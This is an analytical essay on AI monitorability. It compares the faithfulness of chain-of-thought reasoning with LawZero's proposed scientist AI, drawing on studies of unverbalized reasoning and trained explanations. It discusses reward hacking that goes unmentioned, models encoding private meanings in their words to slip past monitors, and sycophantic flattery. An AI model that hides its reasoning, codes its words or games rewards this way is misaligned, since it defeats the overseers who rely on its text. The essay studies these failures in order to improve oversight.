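METR's result is reassuring only for problems that a model can't solve without writing, and there are now fewer such problems. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, including models' need for visible reasoning on hard problems. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that AISI found OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without any written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. In the technical report behind these findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write that some of the properties are weakening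 faster than they had expected.

A clue that takes a strong student 20 minutes to work out would therefore have forced the earlier models to use their scratchpad, but may not force GPT-6 Astra to. The model might still write out its working, as most models do when they have the chance, but monitoring can't depend on that.

Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied where such changes come from. They measured how well a model reasons without a chain of thought and how well it follows instructions about what its chain of thought contains (controllability). Both abilities should make a model harder to monitor. Reasoning without a chain of thought improved as the base model, the network before its later training, got better at predicting ordinary text, and some changes to the network's architecture also improved it.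 Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase controllability.

The first of these findings matters most because base models are trained mainly to predict text better, so a developer who wants a more capable model will tend to get one that relies less on written reasoning. The blog post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) presents further evidence of the same strong correlation.

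Wang and colleagues call their two measures imperfect proxies, and the link between controllability and monitoring seems loose. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared the two across 12 models and found that the relationship varied with the instruction and the monitoring test. As recently as March 2026, OpenAI found controllability surprisingly low and took this as good news.

Direct tests agree with the proxies, however. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and better at controlling its chain of thought. The system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, explains that this means the text contains less incriminating information when the model misbehaves. A monitor can therefore learn less from the text, but this doesn't establish whether Astra's answers depend less on what it writes, or whether the model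 still uses its text and writes down less of what matters.

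## Where findings about chain of thought carry over to theories

LawZero's researchers compare a scientist AI's hypotheses to chains of thought. In the summer paper, Bengio and colleagues write that the Explainer suggests latent statements "analogously to chains of thought". Fornasiere and colleagues compare its output to the thinking of reasoning models, and Bengio described the apparatus around the Predictor as "chain-of-thought style" in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization. If the comparison held exactly, we should expect a scientist AI to omit some of what influenced its answers, as language models sometimes do. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), when a misleading hint influenced language models, they left it out of their text entirely in 11.8% of cases.

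A scientist AI writes general theories, such as "the drug blocks the receptor", that apply to many patients. The Explainer can also write statements for a single question, such as two lemmas that lead to a conjecture, and these are much more like a chain of thought. The table compares a chain of thought with a general theory, and its fourth column shows how each difference affects the risk that a scientist AI's theories are unfaithful.

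| Feature | Chain of thought | General theory | Unfaithfulness | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers it covers | One | Thousands | Less likely | Argument, some indirect tests |
| What its probabilities measure | Whether someone would write the words | Whether the statement is true | Less likely | Argument |
| Data for checking it | Mostly the case at hand | New cases too | Less likely | Argument |
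| Training | Rewards right answers, and sometimes pleasing text | Aims at the posterior | Less likely | Argument |
| Intermediate results | Stores them | Stores none | More likely | Proofs and experiments on language models |
| Time of writing | Just before the answer | Any time | More likely | Experiments on AI agents |
| What reads it | A neural network | A neural network | No difference | Experiments on language models |

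### One theory, many predictions

A chain of thought can be correct and still have no effect on the answer. Barez and colleagues imagine a model that says yes to every question about prime numbers. Asked whether the product of the two smallest primes is greater than their sum, the model can correctly write that 2 × 3 = 6, that 2 + 3 = 5 and that the answer is yes. Only a question whose answer is no would reveal that the model's answers don't depend on its reasoning. A general theory applies to thousands of questions, so researchers have many chances to find one where the network's answer contradicts it.

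Using the same theories for many predictions can also reveal what they leave out. Suppose a scientist AI makes predictions for 1,000 patients, half of them at good hospitals, and draws the truth value of the receptor statement ten times for each patient. Each prediction varies by about 0.08 by chance, so a single answer of 0.75 where the theories imply 0.60 might be luck. But researchers can subtract the theories' prediction from every answer and compare the averages for the two groups of patients. The random error in that difference is only about 0.005, so the hospital's effect of 0.30 would be obvious, and even an effect of 0.02 would be four times the random error. If researchers tested 1,000 different facts from the records this way, there would be only about a 6% chance of any false alarm that large.

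This would show that the hospital, or something correlated with it, affects the answers. The same comparison isn't possible with chains of thought because each one contains its own reasons, so there is no common prediction to subtract. But the method requires a theory that implies a number, and it can only find influences that appear in the records.

Agreement across many questions is weaker evidence that the network uses the theory. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) describes an earlier experiment, MIRAGE, in which language models often predicted new examples correctly without recovering the general rule. *Beyond Prediction* also argues that such tests don't check whether the examples fit only one rule, so a model that states a different rule may have reasoned well. In *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), which used text games with hidden rules, models that stated the rules better also tended to play more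 efficiently. The correlation was 0.54 for models and 0.85 for people, which suggests that stating a rule and acting on it are less closely connected in models. Some models may have succeeded by recalling earlier examples rather than applying a rule.

### Probabilities and new data

A language model gives each word a probability of coming next, so it may score "The drug blocks the receptor" highly because press releases repeat it. When a scientist AI gives that statement a probability of 0.6, the number stands for the probability that the statement is true. Researchers could check this by collecting a few hundred statements with probabilities near 0.6 and seeing whether laboratory tests confirm about 60% of them. This would also test semantic anchoring.

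In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues claim that a scientist AI would have two further advantages over OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1 and o3. Its explanations would need "internal coherence", measured by the joint probability of their statements. They could also reduce the uncertainty of the network's quick answer by a measurable amount.

Neither measure rewards completeness. Suppose the receptor statement has a probability of 0.6, and the Explainer considers adding "patients at this hospital recover more often than usual", which is independent of it and has a probability of 0.95. The joint probability falls to 0.57, so the explanation looks slightly less coherent. Mentioning the hospital wouldn't reduce uncertainty either, because the network's quick answer of 0.75 already includes the hospital's effect. An Explainer trained on this second measure would learn to write down things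 the network hadn't computed, such as the two lemmas, and would gain nothing by disclosing what the network already uses.

Testing on new data protects better against theories that the system fits to its answers afterwards. Suppose a scientist AI makes 100 predictions and then writes a theory to explain them. With enough adjustable constants, the theory could match all 100 regardless of how the network produced them. If it also matches the network's next 100 predictions, for different kinds of patients, it is much less likely to have been merely fitted to the first 100. Checking the theory against whether those patients recover would test its truth instead of its faithfulness. Researchers can test general claims in a chain of thought, such as "most patients respond to this drug", in the same way, but much of a typical chain concerns only the case at hand.

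### What training rewards

Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) quotes researchers who doubt that current training produces faithful chains of thought. Pavel Izmailov, who was on Anthropic's original reasoning-model team, thinks reinforcement learning is unlikely to even encourage them. A scientist AI's Predictor would instead learn to approximate the posterior, and LawZero's rules forbid rewarding it for the effects of its answers, such as pleasing a reader.

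This difference is smaller than it looks. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that when developers reward a reasoning model only for right answers, training shapes the chain of thought only through its contribution to the answer. The paper, which Bengio co-authored, describes such chains as latent variables, the term LawZero uses for the Explainer's statements. Pressure to please readers can still arise if developers score the chain directly. It can also arise if they train the final answers to look good, because the same network usually writes the chain and the answer.

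LawZero's protection also covers the Predictor more fully than the Explainer. The Explainer doesn't have to be trustworthy, so developers could still choose a version whose theories appeal to readers. The Predictor checks each statement, but this wouldn't reveal that an important one was missing.

Training also affects whether words keep their ordinary meanings. Korbak and colleagues think people can usually understand chains of thought because language models first learn to predict human writing. LawZero's Predictor would learn from much the same text, so its words would probably keep their ordinary meanings too, though nobody has tested this.

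### Why a theory is not working memory

The best reason to trust a chain of thought is that a model sometimes can't reach the answer without it. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which process text through a fixed stack of layers. Within one pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, so to do further work on a result from a high layer, the model has to write text and read it back in. Korbak and colleagues conclude that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps must go through the text, which acts as the model's working memory.

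Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure how much a model can do without writing. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of simple operations, each depending on the one before, between one readable piece of text and the next. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, they calculate that it is at most

11,322 + 20 × log₂ T

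where T is the length of the text in tokens. At the model's maximum length, this comes to 11,662 operations. Doubling the length of the question adds only 20 operations to the limit, whereas each token the model writes allows another pass of up to about 11,000.

Some problems need more steps that each depend on the last than any fixed number of passes can provide. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studies one equivalent to following a list of instructions for rearranging five cups and giving their final order. The permitted instructions can lead to 60 different orders, so a guess is right one time in 60. Small transformers that wrote down the order after every instruction were always right, even for the longest lists in the experiment. Erasing this text reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. Models that had learned to answer without writing could handle short lists but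 failed once the lists were too long for their number of layers.

Now suppose we replace the written working with a theory that correctly describes what every instruction does. The theory is short and applies to every list, but it doesn't record the order of the cups after the fortieth instruction. He and colleagues prove that if someone replaces a chain of thought with text that doesn't depend on it, such as filler or a restatement of the question, the model can do no better than some fixed number of passes would. A theory written before the question arrived is also text of this kind, so the theorem covers it. (The result concerns problems that keep getting longer while the network stays the same size, so it doesn't rule out success on short ones.)

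The working-memory argument fails for theories. When a model solves a long cup problem, it must have used its written working, because it couldn't have solved the problem without it. But when a scientist AI gives a correct answer beside a short theory, that doesn't show that the network used the theory. The question may have been easy enough to answer in a single pass, or the system may have done the working somewhere else. A single pass is probably enough, for example, to get from "the drug blocks the receptor" to 0.75.

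A network might still need the information in a theory. In the text game with the herbivores, a language model couldn't predict that watered seeds would grow until it received theories about the game. But a scientist AI's theories come from the same data as its network, so the network may already have the information. The main exception is a theory that took a long search to find, such as a new equation. It stores the result of that search, which is useful for many questions, and the network might be much less accurate without it.

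The argument does carry over to statements written for one question. The two lemmas are intermediate results that the network needs to reach a confident answer. Executable theories avoid the problem in another way. A program for the cups would store their current order in a variable, which anyone could inspect after each step.

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), a study of grade-school mathematics, warns that even text a model needs may show a monitor the wrong derivation.

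Giving a network the right rule doesn't ensure that it applies the rule either. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes a test in which Llama-3.1-70B had to say whether all the numbers in a list were positive. One prompt told it to start by assuming that they were, read from left to right, and change its answer at the first counterexample. This helped with short and medium lists, but accuracy still collapsed on long ones. A network could in principle check all the numbers at once, so a lack of working memory doesn't explain the failure. A scientist AI could similarly state a correct theory and fail to apply it to an unusually large case.

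### Theories written long before the prediction

A language model usually writes its chain of thought just before the answer, whereas a scientist AI might use a theory that is months old. An old theory can't have been made up to justify a new answer, although the system could still pick whichever old theory fits that answer. The greater risk is that the theory no longer has much influence on the network's predictions.

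The closest experiments involve AI agents that keep notes on their past attempts. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four such systems, using 13 language models and nine environments that included household tasks and online shopping. Some notes were raw records of earlier attempts, and others were short, general lessons drawn from them. Emptying the raw records or replacing them with irrelevant ones usually made the agents do much worse, but corrupting the lessons or replacing them with irrelevant advice usually made little difference.

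One of the systems had lessons but no raw records. Removing the lessons made it less successful at tasks on websites, but replacing their words with meaningless symbols had almost no effect. The system seemed to benefit from having a block of advice in its prompt, whatever the advice was. Larger models performed better but were no more sensitive to the content of the lessons.

This is discouraging, because a scientist AI's theories resemble the general lessons more than the raw records. But many of the lessons were vague, and the models often knew enough to answer factual questions without notes. The agents did sometimes follow the lessons, and some failed because a lesson about a web page's layout was out of date. The models also hadn't been trained to use their notes, whereas LawZero would train its Predictor with latent statements as inputs.

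Revising old text can make it worse. In one comparison in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), an agent that kept rewriting its lessons was 43.2% accurate. Accuracy was 50.0% when it only added new lessons and 76.6% when it kept the raw records instead. The rewritten lessons tended to be too general, and later versions built on earlier mistakes. A scientist AI that repeatedly revised its theories could drop distinctions from them that its network had learned from the data and still used.

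LawZero's Predictor keeps no memory between questions, so an old theory can affect an answer only if it is in the current input or was part of the training. This makes it easier to check whether the theory could have had an effect. Developers should save theories as text, even if the network's own format would be more efficient. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that readable memory doesn't increase opaque serial depth, while memory stored as a network's internal activity removes any limit on it.

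### One forecast by two routes

Suppose a language model and a scientist AI both predict a 0.75 chance that the patient at the good hospital will recover. The language model uses a chain of thought and the scientist AI uses the receptor statement, and neither mentions the hospital. The table shows where the hospital could have influenced each prediction. No published experiment seems to have compared the two methods, so the entries are inferred from how each one works.

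| Stage | Could the hospital influence the chain of thought? | Could it influence the answer through a theory? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to write | Yes, by affecting which arguments the model gives | Yes, by affecting which statements the Explainer proposes |
| Judging the evidence | Yes, by changing "may respond" to "should respond well" | Yes, by raising the receptor statement's probability above 0.6, unless semantic anchoring prevents this |
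| Moving to the next step | Yes, because the model can reread the record before each word | No, because a random draw makes the statement true or false |
| Giving the forecast | Yes, because the model reads the record as well as its text | Yes, because the Predictor reads the record as well as the truth value |
| Averaging several runs | No, if ordinary code does it | No, because ordinary code does it |

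Evidence that language models use information they never mention applies most directly to the forecast, which a neural network makes on both routes.

The theory route makes the influence easier to trace because the Predictor's judgements are numbers. If a researcher replaces the good hospital's name with the name of a weaker one, the probability of the receptor statement should stay at 0.6. The two conditional forecasts would fall from 0.95 and 0.45 to 0.65 and 0.15, which would show that the hospital's name affected the prediction at the final step.

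With the language model, the same change might produce a different chain of thought and a forecast of 0.45. The researcher would then have to ask for another forecast, using the old chain of thought with the new record. If this forecast were 0.70, the hospital's name would account for a drop of 0.05 at the final step, and the change in the chain of thought would account for the other 0.25.

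## Can training tie predictions to stated hypotheses?

Developers can try to close the gap between a system's explanations and its predictions during training. They can train the system to explain what its network actually does, or train the network to do what the explanations describe.

In the drug example, the network predicts 0.75 for a patient at a good hospital and gives only the receptor theory as its reason. Training the explanation would keep the prediction at 0.75 and teach the network to add that the hospital matters. Training the prediction would make it depend on the written explanation, so the network would have to mention the hospital or go back to 0.60. A trained explanation can be accurate and still have no influence on the prediction. If the prediction is trained to depend on the text, it can become less accurate, or depend on the text in a way that readers don't understand.

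### Training explanations to describe the network

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, kept the network they wanted to explain fixed. They ran experiments on it, such as deleting part of its input, and trained a second model, the explainer, to predict the results. The explainer was often a copy of the same network. Its training minimized the average, over many questions q, of

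−log p(T(M, q) | q)

Here M is the fixed network, T(M, q) is the result of the experiment that answers q, and p is the probability the explainer assigned to that result.

In one experiment, exam questions ended with a hint such as "Hint: A". The explainer had to predict whether removing the hint would change the network's answer, and if so, to what. In another experiment, the researchers ran the network on "Paris is the capital of", copied in internal activity from a run on "Rome is the capital of", and asked the explainer what the output would be. The table shows how often its predictions were exactly right when the network was Qwen3-8B.

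| Explainer | Removing a hint | Changing internal activity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

The hint changed the answer in about half of cases, but the untrained model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time. Training made a large difference. A model also learned to explain itself better than a different model of similar size did.

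This advantage may come more from similar internal activity than from self-knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 at describing what its own individual features respond to, and its close relative Llama-3-8B scored 77.0 on the same task. A much larger Llama model scored 63.9, or 74.1 when the researchers first aligned its internal activity with Llama-3.1-8B's. If this holds for a scientist AI, an Explainer built from the same network as the Predictor would describe the Predictor better than one built from a separate network.

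The predictions still don't depend on the explanations. The network was fixed throughout, so deleting the explainer would leave every answer unchanged. The explainer also answers questions about an influence somebody has already named, as in the experiments with the fictional shoppers. A doctor could ask about each fact in a patient's record in turn, but the errors would add up. Suppose 10 of 1,000 facts matter and the explainer judges 87% of facts correctly, whether or not they matter. It would flag about 9 of the 10 that matter, along with about 129 that don't.

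### Rewarding explanations that help a reader

Other researchers reward a model for explanations that let an observer predict its behaviour. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model whose explanation is "I refuse prompts if and only if they contain the word 'bomb'". The policy is poor, but if the explanation is accurate, a developer can foresee when the model will refuse too much or too little.

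Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, applied the idea to the written reasoning of models with up to 235 billion parameters. In their method, a model answers pairs of questions, such as one with the sentence "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X" and one without it. A second model, the simulator, reads the first question with the first model's reasoning and answer, and predicts the first model's answer to the other question. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning, up to ten times, to state what influenced it. Training then raises the probability of reasoning that led to correct predictions and lowers the probability of reasoning that misled the simulator.

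After training, the simulator detected 87% of influenced answers on a set of logic questions, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. In one example, a user asks whether it was morally unacceptable for a woman to eat a doughnut her husband was saving, and adds, "I think the answer is no". Before training, the model said the offence was minor and answered no. After training, it reasoned that eating the doughnut was unacceptable, wrote that it would adjust its response to match the user's opinion, and still answered no.

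The training made the model more open about its flattery but did not reduce it. Hase and Potts intended this, since they reward disclosure of an influence whether or not the influence is a good one. They report that the training usually changed accuracy on the questions by only 1 or 2 percentage points.

The improvement was much smaller on ordinary altered questions, where the simulator's accuracy rose by about 2 percentage points. A language model wrote these questions by, for example, changing a mineral mixture to a gas mixture or replacing "most" with "least". On two of the four datasets in the main comparison, the gain came from the model's answers becoming more consistent, and its reasoning was no more helpful than before. Accuracy did not improve on general-knowledge questions.

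The method also had trouble with evidence against an answer. When a planted comment marked an option as incorrect, training raised a combined score for detecting the comment's influence and avoiding false alarms only from 53% to 57%. For evidence in favour of an answer, the score rose from 34% to 72%. The training carried over to new kinds of planted evidence but not to ordinary questions. The hospital in the drug example is an ordinary influence, so the 2-point gain probably better indicates what this training would reveal about it. Training can even backfire, as in *Would this change your answer?*, where trained explanations misled the strongest observers.

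### Sampling rationales from a posterior

Li and colleagues note that developers could also do the reverse and train a model's behaviour to match its explanations. Researchers had earlier tried several ways of making answers depend on text. One of these methods comes from researchers close to Bengio, and Bengio and colleagues cite it when they describe the Explainer.

In 2024, Edward Hu, Bengio and others treated a chain of thought as a latent variable. They trained a language model to write rationales, Z, that connect a question, X, to its known answer, Y. The probability of writing a rationale was supposed to match the posterior:

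P(Z | X, Y) ∝ P(Z | X) × P(Y | X, Z)

The first factor is how likely the original model is to write the rationale, and the second is how likely the right answer is given that rationale. Ordinary reinforcement learning would push the model towards whichever rationale scores highest. Hu and colleagues used generative flow networks, which train the model to produce each rationale with probability proportional to its score, so it continues to generate several good ones. To answer a new question, the system samples rationales and combines the answers they lead to.

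The tasks included judging whether a sentence was subjective or objective and doing multi-step arithmetic with a calculator. When given 10 or 20 labelled sentences, the method was more accurate than ordinary training on the labels, but it had no clear advantage with 50. These results measure accuracy, and the formula shows why they are weak evidence about whether predictions depend on the rationales. Suppose a model might write any of three rationales, and the right answer is that the patient recovers.

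| Rationale | Probability before training | Chance of the right answer | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound argument | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Mistaken argument | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Remark about a coin in Oslo | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.40 |

The training favours the sound argument over the mistaken one. But the remark about the coin keeps its original probability, because it leaves the model's chance of giving the right answer at the average of 0.60. Sampling from the posterior makes helpful rationales more likely but doesn't remove those that have no effect. The remark passed LawZero's consistency check for much the same reason.

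### Training the network to use its reasons

FRODO, which Debjit Paul and colleagues also presented in 2024, aims at dependence directly. Paul and colleagues had first tested twelve language models and found that they didn't reliably use their own intermediate steps. FRODO trains one small model to write reasoning steps and another to answer from them. The second model sees correct steps, z, and altered steps, z′, that support a different answer. It learns to follow both, and to give the right answer, y, a higher probability with the correct steps. A loss of this kind has the form

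max(0, m − [log P(y | x, z) − log P(y | x, z′)])

The loss is zero when the two log probabilities differ by at least the margin m. In effect, the training includes an intervention test and penalizes the network for failing it.

On several sets of common-sense and science questions, FRODO was more accurate than ordinary training on answers and rationales, and its answers depended more on its reasoning. That is encouraging, but in those questions the altered steps clearly imply a different answer. A scientist AI's prediction should often change only slightly when the hypothesis changes. For example, a patient's chance of recovery might be 0.62 if the drug blocks the receptor and 0.60 if it doesn't. A margin of one bit would require the first prediction to be at least twice the second, such as 0.80 and 0.40. Those forecasts would add about 0.12 bits of loss per patient, more than information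 about the hospital removes. A better objective would require the shift that the theory implies, and somebody would have to calculate that shift independently.

Even if FRODO's training teaches a model to follow any reasoning it receives, the model that writes the reasoning may also still choose steps to suit an answer it has already reached.

### Predicting from the text alone

Scott Viteri and colleagues went further in work they call Markovian training. A language model reads a question and writes a chain of thought, and the answer must then be predicted from that text without the question. This is the strict bottleneck that LawZero's design lacks. The reward for a text is roughly

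log P(answer | text) − log P(answer | baseline text)

where the untrained model writes the baseline text. The model therefore earns a reward only for information that makes the answer easier to predict than it was before.

Training raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by more than 30 percentage points. Viteri and colleagues also damaged the chains of thought, for example by deleting or changing characters. This usually worsened the trained model's predictions more than those of a comparison model that could still read the question. The damage test is the evidence that the trained model's predictions depend on its chains of thought. The accuracy gain could have occurred without that dependence, since ordinary reinforcement learning also makes models better at mathematics.

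In the drug example, this reward would favour mentioning the hospital. A text with only the receptor theory leads to a forecast of 0.60 for every patient, and mentioning the hospital as well would raise the reward by an average of 0.069 bits per patient. Neither posterior sampling nor FRODO's margin provides this incentive, because the final step in both can read the hospital's name in the question.

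However, a bottleneck at the last step guarantees only that the answer passes through the text, which may still leave out the reasons. The model that writes the text has read the whole record, so it could work out the forecast internally and write "this patient has a 75% chance of recovery". The final step would depend completely on that sentence, and the prediction would be accurate, but the reader would learn nothing about the receptor or the hospital.

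### When words acquire a private meaning

Training with a bottleneck can also reward the network for changing what its words mean. Suppose the Explainer may write only one sentence about each patient, and the final step can't see the record. The Explainer learns to write "the drug blocks the receptor" for patients at good hospitals and "the drug does not block the receptor" for the others. The final step learns to predict 0.75 from the first sentence and 0.45 from the second. The predictions are then as accurate as they can be, but the sentences about the receptor actually indicate whether the patient is at a good hospital.

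This code would do fairly well on an intervention test. Replacing the first sentence with the second lowers the prediction by 0.30, which is 60% of the 0.50 drop that the receptor theory implies. The code would also do better than the honest theories on a re-derivation test. A reader who takes the sentences literally predicts 0.80 and 0.30, which disagrees with the network by about 0.041 bits per patient, compared with 0.069 for the honest theories, which left out the hospital. The reader could not learn from either result that the sentences are really about hospitals.

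The two sentences contradict each other, which exposes the code. Whether the drug blocks the receptor doesn't depend on where the patient is treated, so anyone who compared explanations across patients would notice that the theory changes with the hospital. A laboratory measurement would also expose the code. This is the idea behind semantic anchoring. Tests that look at one answer at a time would miss the problem.

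A hidden meaning adds to the network's description length, which it "has to earn back", as Bengio and colleagues put it. With enough data it could. If the special rule for hospitals took 700 bits to describe, it would make up for them after about 10,000 patients. LawZero's final step has less need for such a rule, since it can read the hospital's name directly. This direct access lets the Predictor bypass its stated hypotheses, but it also removes much of the incentive to corrupt them. Developers who removed the access to make predictions depend more strictly on the hypotheses would have to watch the meanings of words much more closely.

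Evidence that networks do this is mixed. The leakage experiments showed that concept bottleneck models often hide extra information in their concept scores. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues' paraphrasing test found no sign of a code in a language model's reasoning, but the model had not been trained to pack information into its reasoning. In 2025, Joey Skaf and colleagues penalized a language model for using certain words in the reasoning it needed for its task. The model replaced them with other words and kept solving the task in the same way. It also learned to replace words of the same kind that had never been penalized.

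Skaf and colleagues used a penalty to produce this behaviour in simple tasks. Their result shows that a network can adopt substitutes for ordinary words and keep using them, but it does not show that a reward for accurate prediction would be enough to cause this. No published experiment seems to have tested for private meanings in a system that learns the probabilities of latent statements, as LawZero's would.

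Developers can make a private code harder to sustain by having another model paraphrase each statement before the final step uses it. They can also check whether an unrelated model predicts equally well from the text, as Viteri and colleagues did. Neither method would work against the receptor code, because its two sentences differ in their ordinary meaning. A careful paraphrase would preserve that difference, and an unrelated model would still benefit somewhat from it.

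### Google's accidental penalty

Training can also unintentionally make explanations less faithful. In October 2026, Google described a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task without doing it as intended, accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the case to explain why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

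Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared in the reasoning, fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

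If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, and the number it mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. The 61% drop in terminology would therefore overstate how much disclosure the penalty removed. The model may still have mentioned most of its shortcuts but used fewer incriminating words. A developer who watched only the terminology would have made the worse mistake of concluding that the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

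The cause is fairly clear because mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a similar Google run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning. The result still comes from one small run, so the exact percentages may not apply to larger models.

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, describe how penalizing shortcuts that a monitor detects can teach a model to take undetectable ones. They instead confine what the model learns from detected shortcuts to a designated set of parameters, which they delete after training. This prevented even some shortcuts that the monitor couldn't detect, though they tried it only with small models and simple monitors.

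### Would LawZero's objective avoid this pressure?

LawZero's objective, J, has no term for how a statement reads. Bengio and colleagues also require the posterior to be its only minimum, which rules out adding a penalty on unwelcome statements to the Predictor's training. Take the earlier case of an agent's code, where the Predictor gives "this code deletes the backups" a probability of 0.5. Suppose developers add a penalty equal to the probability, p, that the Predictor gives to this alarming statement. With a standard logarithmic score, training would then minimize

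−0.5 log p − 0.5 log(1 − p) + p

This penalty moves the minimum away from the posterior, from p = 0.5 to p = 0.29, so the requirement excludes it. The implied probability of harm falls from 0.21 to 0.13, so a guardrail with a limit of 0.15 would let the code run.

The requirement doesn't cover the Explainer, whose training objective Bengio and colleagues leave open. If a penalty made the Explainer stop proposing the statement about backups, the Predictor might still give the right probability of harm in a direct answer. The user would then see an accurate warning without the reason for it. Something similar happened in Google's run, where the model's written account of its behaviour didn't match what it did.

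Pressure could also come from developers' choices. LawZero expects that if the system explained its data by means of a hidden agent with goals, people could find this in the Explainer's statements. Developers who found such statements would want to change the system. Bengio and colleagues allow developers to choose between versions of the Predictor within a training run only by measures computed from the fixed data. But if developers kept changing the design between runs until such statements disappeared, they would be selecting for systems that don't write them, whether or not the underlying problem was fixed.

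So the objective would avoid Google's penalty if developers implemented it exactly as LawZero describes and extended the same rule to the Explainer. But Google's penalty was accidental, and a written requirement doesn't prevent accidents. To check for one, developers could run a comparison like Google's, training two small versions of the system, hiding the Explainer's statements from every automatic grader in only one of them, and seeing whether both disclose the same things.
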